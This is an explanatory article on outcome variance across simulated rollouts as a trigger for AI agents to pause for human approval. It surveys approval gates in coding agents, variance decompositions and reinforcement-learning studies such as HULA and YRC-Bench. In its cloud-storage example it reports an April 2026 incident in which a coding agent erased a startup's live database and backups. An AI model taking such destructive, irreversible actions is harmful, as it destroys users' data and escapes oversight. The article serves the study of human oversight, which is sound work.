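# Using outcome variance across rollouts to decide when AI agents should pause for human approval

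## What are rollouts, decision points and approval gates?

Outcome variance across rollouts is a proposed signal for when an AI agent should ask a person before acting. Software simulates several ways the task could continue from the current step and scores how each one ends. The agent waits for approval if the scores differ widely and carries on if they hardly differ. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn from trial and reward. Researchers now run closely related experiments on agents built from language models.

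### How an agent works, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a system, here usually built on such a model, that takes a sequence of actions in an environment to finish a task. The environment might be a web browser, a programmer's terminal or a company's file store. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as a cycle in which the agent reasons about the current state, issues an action and receives an observation. The model reads the task and the history so far, then writes some reasoning and an instruction that ordinary software can execute, such as a search or a line of code. The software runs the instruction and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before writing its next instruction. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) prints a very short run in which the agent gets a question,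 thinks, calls a search tool, reads the result and gives its final answer on the second turn. Harder tasks take many more turns.

The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen. A language-model agent's policy is usually random because the model draws each word or word-piece from a probability distribution, so the agent may search for different things in two runs from the same history. If the policy and the environment were both fully predictable, every continuation from a given step would be identical and there would be no outcome variance to measure.

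A decision point is a step at which the agent is about to act and could still be paused. A rollout is one continuation, real or simulated, from a decision point to the end of the task. People who train agents often use "rollout" more narrowly to mean a complete attempt from the beginning, and "trajectory" to mean the record of that attempt. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, defines a trajectory as one attempt at a task by the current policy, made up of the model's messages, its tool calls and the environment's replies. Training already relies on comparing such attempts. *ROSE* (2026) describes a setup in which several copies of an environment start from the same state, the agent works through each copy separately, and a program scores each finished attempt with a single number.

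This comparison can start from any point in a task. Branching means restoring one saved state several times and running a different next action from each copy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, branched in the middle of failed attempts. They replaced one of the agent's actions with an alternative from a stronger model, let the original agent continue to the end, and checked whether the task now succeeded.

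A rollout's return is its total score. In the simplest case, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus any penalties. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps that Li, Duan and colleagues used, scores a task 1 if every automated test of the apps' final state passes and 0 otherwise. Other tasks give partial credit. In WebShop, a simulated store, the score depends on how well the purchased product matches the instruction.

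The mean of the return is its average over rollouts, and the variance is the average squared distance of the returns from that mean. If five of ten rollouts from the same decision point succeed, the mean is 0.5, every return is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible when each return is 0 or 1. With nine successes and one failure, the variance drops to 0.09, and with ten successes or ten failures, it is zero. From here on, outcome variance means the variance of the return over rollouts that start at the same decision point.

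### Approval gates in 2026

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or rejects it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and finds approval gates in 15 of them. The designs differ mainly in what makes the agent stop.

Some gates stop the agent before practically every action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent can read files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manus, another agent in the survey, asks before every terminal command. The person typically sees the raw command and can allow it, refuse it or, in many systems, tell the software to stop asking about similar commands. Wang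 and colleagues object to letting people turn off these requests because each click permanently widens what the agent may do unsupervised, and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow it again.

A gate can also require approval for certain categories of action. In one mode, Claude Code edits files without asking but still requests approval for other commands. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a policy that lets a trusted set of commands run freely and requires approval for anything else. Under another policy, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks only when it needs to go beyond it. Sandboxes prevent many interruptions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer approval prompts in Claude Code. Category rules are easy to apply and predictable for users, but they are crude, since the same command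 may delete a scratch file or the only copy of a customer database.

When users approve a whole plan, they make one large decision instead of dozens of small ones. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore but cannot edit anything until the user accepts its plan. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits finished code. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen much of the environment, so the plan may leave out the choice that turns out to matter.

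Another approach is escalation on low confidence, in which the agent hands over when its confidence falls below some level. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, supports this directly. Escalation is a form of deferral, which means handing a decision to a human or a stronger system instead of acting. It is the existing method most similar to the outcome-variance rule, but confidence usually concerns the action or answer the agent has just produced, while outcome variance concerns what happens afterwards.

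Some agents can send approval requests to another model instead of a person. Codex can route them to a second agent. In Claude Code, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started since 14 August 2026 in a mode where a classifier, a second model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Four months earlier, Wang and colleagues had found no production system that screened actions by estimated risk, and none of the triggers in their survey involved running the task forward to see how it might end. Now that automated checks are in use, a new trigger for human approval has to improve on them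 as well as on the older approval prompts.

### The proposal

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) gave an early and exact version of the rule. At every step, their agent, HULA, estimates the variance of the return from its current state. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the agent takes an action supplied by an expert. Otherwise, it follows its own policy. The researchers reasoned that when variance is high, the agent might do very badly or very well without help, while low variance leaves less room for help to change the result. The expert in their experiments was an oracle that always supplied the best move in a small grid world, so the results involve no human judgement.

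For a language-model agent with a human approver, the procedure would run as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action. The software holds it and saves the state of the task.
2. From copies of that state the agent runs *K* rollouts to the end of the task, choosing its next action afresh in each one.
3. A scoring program gives each rollout a return *R*ₖ. The software computes their mean *R̄* and their variance, *V* = (1/*K*) Σ (*R*ₖ − *R̄*)².
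4. If *V* exceeds a threshold *ε*, a person sees the pending action and allows or rejects it. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The threshold *ε* sets how often the agent asks for approval. The agent never asks if *ε* is very high, and asks at almost every decision point if *ε* is close to zero. No single value suits all tasks, because variance depends on the units of the return. For example, a return measured in dollars has a variance in squared dollars.

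This version differs from HULA in two ways. First, HULA learned to estimate variance during training and simulated nothing when making a decision, whereas a language-model agent following the steps above has to run its rollouts at each decision. Second, HULA's expert supplied a better action, but a person at an approval gate may only be able to answer yes or no, and a "no" improves the result only if the agent then finds a better action.

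The rollouts must also leave the real environment unchanged, or they would do the damage that the gate exists to prevent. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) considers simulation feasible in well-defined environments such as games and code execution, but much harder in open-ended ones. A language model asked to imagine the consequences of its own actions may invent some and leave out others. The paper proposes showing simulated futures to the person who has to decide. In its example, an AI travel agent wants to book a flight with a one-hour connection, and the user sees that option marked with a 30% risk of delay, next to a later flight that costs $50 more. The paper offers this as a concept that has not been tested on users, and it does not propose using the spread of the futures to decide when to ask. The two uses would combine easily, since the rollouts that caused a pause could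 also be used to explain it.

### Why the idea appeals

Li, Zeng and colleagues observe that many of an agent's steps involve trivial actions or offer few real alternatives. Their training method reached its results with supervision at only 16% of the steps in its trajectories, which suggests that the choices that determine whether a task succeeds can be a small minority. But 16% is not an estimate of how often a person should intervene. The method looked only at failed attempts, used a scoring model to pick candidate steps, and kept those where a stronger model's alternative led to success.

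Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, provide some evidence on the value of choosing when to intervene. They trained a supervising model to rank states by how much an intervention there would change the final outcome. They measured that change by running several continuations with and without the intervention. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. The gain grew to 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible, so limiting the software supervisor's interventions mostly served to save computation.

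Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. Anthropic's data suggest that many users end up approving by reflex. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to call for support as an optimisation problem. The goal is to call for support as rarely as possible while keeping the share of cases where support would have helped and the agent went ahead alone below a chosen limit. The paper proves that the best policy is a threshold on the value of support, defined as the probability that support would materially improve the output. The outcome-variance rule is also a threshold, but it uses variance instead of that probability, and the main open question is whether variance is an adequate substitute.

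### An agent tidying cloud storage

As a running example, we will use three steps taken by an agent told to tidy a company's cloud storage by archiving finished projects and clearing out what nobody needs.

Early on, the agent picks a search query to find folders that nobody has opened for a long time. Most wordings return much the same folders, and if one returns nothing useful, the agent can try another. Rollouts from this point take different paths but have about the same outcome. A gate before every action would interrupt someone here for no benefit.

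Later the agent finds two projects with nearly identical names. One ended last year, and a team is still working in the other. The agent has to decide which to archive and cannot tell from the folder names. Some rollouts archive the finished project, and the task ends well. Others archive the live one, and the team finds its files missing from their usual place the next morning. The proposal is meant for cases like this, where outcomes differ across rollouts and an employee who knows the projects could identify the right one in seconds. A plan approved at the outset would probably have included only the instruction "archive finished projects", which both choices appear to follow.

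Finally, the agent deletes an old backup. In nearly every rollout nothing bad follows, because nobody needs the backup again, so a handful of simulations may show no spread in outcomes. Yet the deletion can't be undone, and in the rare case where the backup holds the only good copy of something, the loss could be far worse than a misfiled project. Something similar happened in April 2026, when a coding agent erased a startup's live database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting service let one call delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume.

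## What does the spread of outcomes at a decision point measure?

The outcome-variance rule compares the variance in outcomes across rollouts with a threshold. This variance can be high because the agent might choose either a good action or a bad one next, or because the outcome is highly uncertain whatever it does next. A person who approves or rejects the next action can stop a bad choice, but can do much less about uncertainty that remains whichever action the agent takes.

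### The formula and its two parts

Let *s* stand for the situation at a decision point, including the task, the history so far and the condition of the environment. Let *a* be the next action and *R* the return. With E for an average over all possible rollouts, the outcome variance is

Var(*R* | *s*) = E[*R*² | *s*] − (E[*R* | *s*])²

A finite set of simulated rollouts estimates this quantity with some sampling error.

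Splitting it takes one more definition. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* at *s* and then carries on under its usual policy. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, gives

Var(*R* | *s*) = Varₐ[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] + Eₐ[Var(*R* | *s*, *a*)]

The between-action variance, Varₐ[*Q*(*s*, *a*)], measures how far apart the expected returns of the possible next actions are, weighting each action by how often the agent would choose it. The within-action variance, Eₐ[Var(*R* | *s*, *a*)], measures how much returns still vary after the agent has committed to an action, averaged over the actions with the same weights. The two add up to the total variance.

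Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define the importance of a state as the average drop in the variance of the return once the action is known. This drop is the between-action variance. It is small when knowing which action the agent will take barely helps you predict how the task will end.

*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of within-action variance from a simulated household, where an agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four attempts that had reached the same state, the agent washed the pot in the sink, which does nothing to cool it. One attempt succeeded through later actions, and the other three failed. With success as 1 and failure as 0, the returns have a variance of 0.19, even though the agent took the same action each time. An existing training method gave the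 washing strong credit in the successful attempt and penalized it in the others. *AdaStep* corrects for this by scaling such credit by the between-action share of the total variance, which is close to 1 when the choice of action explains the results and close to 0 when later events do.

### Success-or-failure tasks

When the return can only be 0 or 1, *R*² equals *R*, so both averages in the variance formula depend only on the probability of success, *p*:

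Var(*R* | *s*) = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Variance peaks at 0.25 when the success probability *p* is 0.5 and is symmetrical around that point, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has the same variance as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

That shape is convenient for training. *MMR1* (2025), on training models to reason about images and text, uses the same expression in a score for reward variance, with the observed success rate in place of *p*. A method that learns by comparing attempts learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail, so problems at both extremes are equally unhelpful. The users of an approval gate, however, would presumably like to hear about an agent heading for failure nine times in ten, and have little reason to hear about one heading for success nine times in ten.

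On such tasks, a variance threshold amounts to a band of success rates. At a threshold of 0.16, the agent asks for approval when its success rate is between 20% and 80%, so it would go ahead without asking if its chance of success were 15%.

### Five decision points

Five invented cases show what the total includes and omits. In each, the agent has two possible next actions and is equally likely to take either.

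- **A.** One action leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.
- **B.** Both actions lead to success 50% of the time.
- **C.** Both actions always lead to failure.
- **D.** Whichever action the agent takes, the return is 1 with probability 0.98 and −50 with probability 0.02.
- **E.** Whichever action the agent takes, the return is 1 with probability 0.98 and +52 with probability 0.02.

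In A, the overall success rate is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. Each action's expected return lies 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the between-action variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Once the agent has acted, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either action. The choice of action therefore accounts for 64% of the total variance. A corresponds to the agent with two similarly named projects, where picking the right one largely decides the result.

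B has the same success rate and the same total variance of 0.25 as A, but its between-action variance is zero because the choice of next action doesn't affect the chance of success. Suppose the file server drops its connection half the time and ruins the job, whichever folder the agent starts with. A gate that uses only total variance would be as likely to stop the agent in B as in A, but in B the person would have no reason to prefer either action.

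C has a variance of zero because every rollout fails, and the variance would also be zero if every rollout succeeded. The agent therefore continues without pausing, even though it is certain to fail. If it lacks permission to archive anything, for example, it never asks someone who could grant that permission.

D and E each have two possible outcomes 51 points apart, so each has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02 × 51², or about 51, which is roughly 200 times the variance of A. Their averages differ, at −0.02 for D and 2.02 for E, because D has a small risk of disaster and E has a small chance of a windfall. Variance doesn't capture this difference because it squares each distance from the mean, which removes its direction. Counting only the squared shortfalls below the mean would separate the two, since shortfalls contribute 49.96 of the variance in D and only 1.02 in E. Both calculations depend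 on the 2% event appearing in the rollouts, and a handful of rollouts will usually miss it.

### Chance, and choices still to come

In B, the within-action variance came from luck with the file server, but it can also come from the agent's later decisions. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) works out how these accumulate. Suppose the agent's choices are the only source of randomness and the only reward comes at the end. The outcome variance at a step then equals the between-action variance there plus the average outcome variance at the next step. Applying this repeatedly until the task ends shows that the total is a sum of between-action variances, one for each decision from the current one onward. Li calls the states where this variance reaches a chosen level critical forks.

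In the cloud-storage example, the agent's choice of search query makes almost no difference to the outcome, but each rollout continues to the end of the task. If the agent will later have to choose between the two confusing project folders, about half the rollouts from the search step will archive the wrong one. Total variance is already 0.25 at that step and stays at 0.25 through every harmless step before the choice. Rollouts from the search step agree only if no such choice comes later. A gate based on total variance could therefore interrupt someone ten times for harmless actions before the agent reaches the folders. Between-action variance would stay near zero until the agent had to pick one.

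*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variance in returns comes from the next action in Craftax, an open-world survival game. The software copied the game at regular intervals, ran seven 20-step continuations from each copy, and kept the most promising one as the real game. The players were trained game agents without a language model, and no person was involved. For the stronger of two agents, all seven continuations began with the same action at 84.9% of these points. Differences between first actions accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in that agent's returns, compared with 40.5% for the weaker agent.

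To find the source of the stronger agent's spread, Admoni and colleagues then gave all seven continuations the same random game events but left the agent's own choices random. The spread, measured as the best of the seven returns minus their average, fell from 0.455 to 0.142, so about 69% of it had come from luck in the game. Most of the rest must have come from choices after the first, since the first choices seldom differed. These continuations lasted only 20 steps, so they were not full rollouts, and an agent that edits files faces less randomness than one playing this game. Still, a gate using total variance would have stopped this agent mostly for reasons unrelated to the action awaiting approval. That action accounted for a much higher share of the weaker agent's spread, which suggests that the problem gets worse as agents become more decisive.

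### Other ways to measure how much a choice matters

Researchers have long wanted to identify the important moments in a task, often so that a teacher can save its advice for them. Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a software teacher that could advise a learning agent only a limited number of times, and found that the effect of a fixed amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a rule called importance advising, in which the teacher gives advice only in states whose importance exceeds a threshold. Besides variance, three other measures could be used to score a state's importance.

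The range is the highest *Q* among the available actions minus the lowest. It is the difference between the best choice and the worst.

The best action's *Q* minus the average *Q* measures how much better the best action is than a typical one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use this difference to identify states where acting at random would be much worse than acting well. In their example, whether a self-driving car speeds up or slows down a little hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it matters a great deal if the vehicle in front brakes hard.

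Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over actions, regardless of their outcomes. For action probabilities π(*a*), it is −Σ π(*a*) log₂ π(*a*). An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally likely to take either of two actions has an entropy of 1 bit.

| State | Total variance | Between-action | Within-action | Range of *Q* | Best minus average *Q* | Entropy (bits) |
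|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one good action, one bad | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B: even odds either way | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: certain failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: rare disaster | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E: rare windfall | 51 | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy is the same in all five rows. Researchers also disagree about whether high or low entropy is the warning sign. They often take high entropy to mean that an agent is unsure, but Huang and colleagues use *low* entropy to identify critical states. Their agents had learned to act as randomly as they could without losing reward, so a firm preference for one action meant that the choice mattered. Even with these agents, Huang and colleagues found the measure based on *Q* more reliable than entropy.

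*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for between-action variance. When two actions are drawn independently from the agent's policy, the variance equals half the probability that they differ, multiplied by the average squared gap in *Q* when they do. In A, that is ½ × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.16. Entropy reflects only how readily the draws differ, not the size of the gap in *Q*. An agent split between two wordings of the same search therefore has high entropy even though the gap is zero.

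The same paper tested whether an agent's hesitation shows where its choices matter, using a small language-model agent in simulated household tasks. It compared pairs of steps from the same attempt, 64 steps in all, and treated the step where the agent's original response was less probable as the more surprising one. Two newly sampled responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising steps, against 10% at the less surprising ones. But estimated between-action variance was, if anything, lower at the more surprising steps (0.17 against 0.25, on a scale where success scores up to 10), and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a difference in either direction. The result doesn't support the idea, but the test had little power because all eight responses sampled to estimate the variance produced the same action at 47 of the 64 steps.

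The spread that Admoni and colleagues used looks like best minus average *Q*, but it uses the returns of individual rollouts. With seven rollouts it averages 0.49 in both A and B, so it is no better than total variance at separating a real choice from a coin toss. It does separate D from E, but it averages about 5.7 for the rare windfall and only 1.0 for the rare disaster, which is unhelpful for safety. That suits software meant to find and keep lucky continuations. In an exploratory comparison, keeping them raised the agent's average score, while the share of games ending below half the usual score rose from 3.0% to 6.1%. The two sets of games were not closely matched, so this increase is suggestive at most.

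### Which actions count, and how much

The range, best minus average *Q*, and between-action variance agree on all five states, since each is zero exactly when every action considered has the same expected return. They differ when the agent strongly prefers one action. The two actions from A have success rates of 90% and 10%. If the agent picks one of them 98% of the time, the range is still 0.8, but the between-action variance drops from 0.16 to 0.0125, whichever action the agent prefers.

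One response is to weight all actions equally, as Karino and colleagues do. In their test maze, a column of cliffs with a single gap in the middle divides the start from the goal. Importance is highest in the gap, where a step up or down is fatal. In the video game Breakout, their method marks the moments when the paddle has to move towards the ball, and stops marking them once the paddle is certain to reach it. A person would pick out the same moments, but these games offer only a few actions. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a driver on a straight, empty road to show a difficulty with equal weighting. Turning the wheel sharply would put the car into a wall, so in one sense every moment is critical. They suggest that weighting each action by the chance that the driver will take it is closer to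 what people mean by a critical moment.

The argument for weighting is even stronger for a language-model agent, because its possible actions include every command it could write, and at almost any step some of those commands would be disastrous. The range of outcomes across all of them would therefore be large at almost every step. The range across a few sampled commands depends on which ones are drawn, and anyone can inflate it by adding a terrible option. Admoni and colleagues tried five ways of making their seven continuations more varied. Some changed the measured spread by as much as a factor of two, but none gave the agent better results than its natural variation did.

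Between-action variance, weighted by the agent's own policy, therefore best fits the claim that the next choice matters. It is 0.16 in A, where the claim is true, and zero in B, where it is false. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on success-or-failure tasks, dividing this variance by the current success rate gives the expected gain in success rate from replacing the agent's action with one drawn from its successful attempts at the same point. In A that gain is 0.32. This does not establish that a human reviewer would achieve a similar gain.

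Low between-action variance can arise in different ways. A value of 0.0125 could come from an agent that picks its favourite action 98% of the time when the two actions' success rates differ by 80 points, or from one that splits evenly between actions whose success rates differ by 22 points. Li shows that, for two-way choices, also knowing the entropy distinguishes these cases. It is about 0.14 bits in the lopsided case and 1 bit in the even one. The lopsided case is more worrying if the favourite is wrong, but the variance and entropy aren't enough to determine whether it is.

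*Q* also depends on how well the agent will perform later. Spielberg and Azaria observe that a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional. Suppose an agent must make two choices in a row, with even odds of getting each right, and one mistake ruins the task. The between-action variance is 0.25 at the second choice but only 0.0625 at the first, because even the right first choice leads to success only half the time. If a person were sure to correct the second choice at a later pause, the variance at the first would also be 0.25. Rollouts in which the agent always works alone therefore understate how much its early choices matter when a person will help with later ones.

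## Has outcome variance worked for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Outcome variance has worked in small grid worlds. Singi and colleagues' agent, HULA, asked an expert for help wherever its returns varied most, and scored higher than it did without help. That experiment is the closest to a direct test of the outcome-variance rule. It followed more than two decades of research on which moments in a task a teacher should focus on.

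### Spending a limited supply of advice

Torrey and Taylor trace the range of *Q*, the best action's expected return minus the worst's, to Jeffery Clouse's 1996 thesis on apprenticeship learning. Clouse reasoned that a small range meant the learner could not tell its options apart, so he had it ask a teacher for advice in those cases. In 2013 Torrey and Taylor instead had the teacher, a fully trained agent, calculate the range from its own estimates and give advice where the range was large.

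In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 pieces of advice over the student's whole training, or about half the moves in one well-played game. Saving advice for important states usually worked slightly better than giving it all at the start. Saving it for important states where the student was about to make a mistake worked better still. This required the student to announce its next move, as an agent does at an approval gate.

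This teacher had to watch every move, which a human supervisor would want to avoid. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) let the student decide when to call the teacher. The game was again Pac-Man, and software again filled both roles. A teacher that watched constantly and corrected mistakes in important states brought the student to an average of 3,056 points after 200 training games, compared with 2,688 for the next best strategy. But that teacher had to assess about 72,000 states, compared with at most 6,400 when the student chose when to ask.

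A combined strategy, in which the student called the teacher when its own range of *Q* was large and the teacher then judged whether the state was important, did about as well as constant watching. It modestly reduced the number of states the teacher assessed, to about 65,000. Calling at random produced less learning and took more of the teacher's attention. Calling when the range was small, as Clouse's learner did, was worse than calling at random, because a small range often meant that no available move would do much harm. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a weaker guide in tasks where the agent can easily undo its mistakes.

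### Critical states, for people and for learning

In 2018, Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing a program's critical states, where the best action's *Q* is far above the average, would help people judge when to take over from it. In their main study, 60 people recruited online assessed two driving programs. The better program crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw ten critical states from each program, some randomly chosen states, or a minute of driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse program.

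An earlier study of 72 people, using the video game Pong, was less encouraging. Almost half the participants said they would take over at a critical moment, even after seeing the program act correctly in similar situations. People seem to find it easier to recognise critical moments than to recognise when a program needs help with them. Neither study used critical states to interrupt anyone, and participants only answered questions about what they would do.

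Spielberg and Azaria (2019) used the same idea to speed up learning in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*. They used a human trainer or a rule of thumb to score each state's criticality from 0 to 1. After leaving a state, the agent added up the scores of the states it passed through and updated its estimate for the first state once the total reached 1. A single update could therefore span a stretch of states where the agent's choices didn't matter. In a simple shooting game, where choices matter only until the agent fires, the method reached an average score of zero after about 100 games, while ordinary Q-learning took about 1,400.

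Karino and colleagues calculated each state's importance automatically, as the variance of *Q* over equally weighted actions. During training, their agent took the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time in the most important tenth of states and explored more elsewhere. In the maze with a gap between cliffs, this reduced the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450. Knowing where choices matter helped the agent learn, but an agent can benefit from being careful at a cliff edge without needing human help there.

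### How HULA learns the variance

HULA, a method Singi and colleagues published in 2023, uses the variance of an agent's return to decide when the agent should ask for help. It builds on Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the expected return for each action in each state and updates it after every step. HULA adds a second estimate, *M*, of the expected *squared* return. The variance is then *M* − *Q*².

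The rule for updating *M* comes from splitting the return into the reward for the current step, *r*, and the return from the next step onwards, *R*′:

*R* = *r* + γ*R*′

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Squaring both sides gives

*R*² = *r*² + 2γ*rR*′ + γ²*R*′²

and taking averages, with *Q*′ and *M*′ as the estimates at the next step, gives

*M* = *r*² + 2γ*rQ*′ + γ²*M*′

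After each training step, the software moves its value of *M* slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contains the same equation without discounting and credits the original derivation to Sobel in 1982. It also explains that using *M* makes learning from data easier, because the equations for *Q* and *M* are linear and a direct equation for the variance is not.

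The formula printed in the HULA paper omits *r* from the middle term, so anyone who copies it will get badly wrong answers. Suppose a step gives a reward of −0.1 and then leads to a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, with no discounting. The fixed reward doesn't change the spread, so the variance should be 0.25. The correct formula gives *M* = 0.01 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.41, and since *Q* is 0.4, the variance is 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. The printed formula gives *M* = 1.51 and a variance of 1.35, which is impossible for two outcomes only 1 apart. The variances that HULA learned mostly resemble those from direct sampling, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

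Once trained, HULA compares this variance with the threshold *ε* at every step. When it acts alone, it takes the action with the highest *Q*. Since it never chooses at random, its between-action variance is always zero, so only within-action variance can trigger a request.

### Three grid worlds

In each test, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Two of the grids were slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step carried a small penalty, and in the "trap world" hitting a trap ended the attempt. The "shortcut world" also had a quicker but risky route through an alley. In the third world, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 patch of cells around it, and some places looked identical, so it could not always tell where it was.

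Singi and colleagues compared HULA with an agent that treated calling the expert as one of its actions. This agent was penalized for each call during training, because otherwise it would have learned to call every time. Training one such agent for the slippery worlds took about 70,000 calls to the expert, while training HULA took none. The researchers varied HULA's threshold and the other agent's penalty, then plotted average return against the number of calls made after training.

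They also checked HULA's estimates against the true variance, which they measured by running the same policy many times without help. The table shows the share of states with the highest true variance that HULA also ranked highest.

| World | Top 5 | Top 10 | HULA's returns for the same number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | 0.8 | 0.8 | Similar to the penalty-trained agent's |
| Shortcut | 0.2 | 0.6 | Lower |
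| Limited view | 0.8 | 0.7 | Higher with more than two and up to eight calls, similar with more |

HULA did better with an expert than without one in all three worlds. It also needed only one round of training, because the researchers could change the threshold afterwards. The penalty-trained agent had to be retrained for each penalty, and in the shortcut world no penalty produced an agent that could finish the task with only two calls.

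HULA did worse in the shortcut world because it learned without the expert's help. The penalty-trained agent headed for places where it would get help, including the alley. HULA had learned a route that avoided risky places, so it often missed those where the expert would have been most useful. An AI agent that plans as though nobody will help may similarly avoid a good approach that needs one human decision.

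### Why variance suited these tests

In the slippery worlds, the expert's moves never slipped. An agent next to a trap could choose the right direction and still fall in, but the same move was certain to succeed when the expert made it. The expert removed the slipping that caused the variance, so the expert's help was bound to be valuable where variance was high. By contrast, a person who approves a correct move at an approval gate doesn't make it any less likely to slip.

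The world with a limited view is a better model for human approval because the variance came from the agent not knowing where it was, while the expert saw the whole map. The cloud-storage agent similarly lacks information that the employee who knows the two projects has. HULA's best result against the penalty-trained agent came in this world, which gives some support to using variance where people know things the agent does not.

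However, the experiments did not compare HULA with several simpler rules, such as asking at random or asking when expected return is low. Even randomly timed calls would have prevented some slips. The experiments therefore show that asking where variance is high can help, but not that it is better than other ways of choosing when to ask.

### A poor result on robot arms

Two of HULA's developers later tested a version of it on simulated robot arms. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) compared four methods by how many steps of remote control by an operator each needed to succeed every time. The paper's own method measured how much the robot's possible next movements diverged. The HULA version learned its variance estimates from recorded data instead of by trial and error.

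The HULA variant needed the most help in all three tasks. On average it took 55.7 steps of assistance to lift unfamiliar objects, 54.0 to stack cups and 21.7 to open the right drawer. The new method needed 16.9, 5.4 and 8.0 steps, and the other two methods fell in between. He and colleagues suggest that the variant could not make use of rare rewards when learning from recordings. If so, the result is better evidence that variance is hard to learn than that it is a poor signal.

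But better estimates of outcome variance would not have helped with stacking the cups or lifting the unfamiliar objects. The policy behind the new method always failed at these tasks without help. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its outcome variance on them was zero, so even a gate that measured variance perfectly would never have called the operator. The new method did call the operator, because the robot's proposed movements differed from one another even though all of them led to failure.

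### YRC-Bench

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues made a broader comparison of ways to ask for help in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a coordination rule decides at each step whether the agent or an expert acts. The agent has never worked with the expert before, and the test tasks differ from those it trained on. The 19 environments are three grid-based tasks, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. All the experts are software, either agents trained on the test tasks or hand-written programs.

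Each call to the expert subtracts a share of the expert's average reward per step from the agent's reward. The share ranges from zero to one, and at one, an agent that always calls the expert earns a total of about zero. Danesh and colleagues combined the results at different penalties into a single score, so a rule had to do well under both small and large penalties.

The researchers compared 23 methods. The simplest always called the expert, never called, or called at random. Others called when the agent had low confidence in its next action, using measures such as entropy or the gap between its two most probable actions. A third group called when a situation looked unlike anything in training. To estimate an upper limit on performance, the researchers also trained coordination rules directly on the test tasks with the expert present. No method used the variance of returns.

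No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Calling at random, at a preset frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Methods based on confidence clearly outperformed those based on unfamiliarity in ten environments. Most fell well below the upper limit, especially in the video games and robot tasks.

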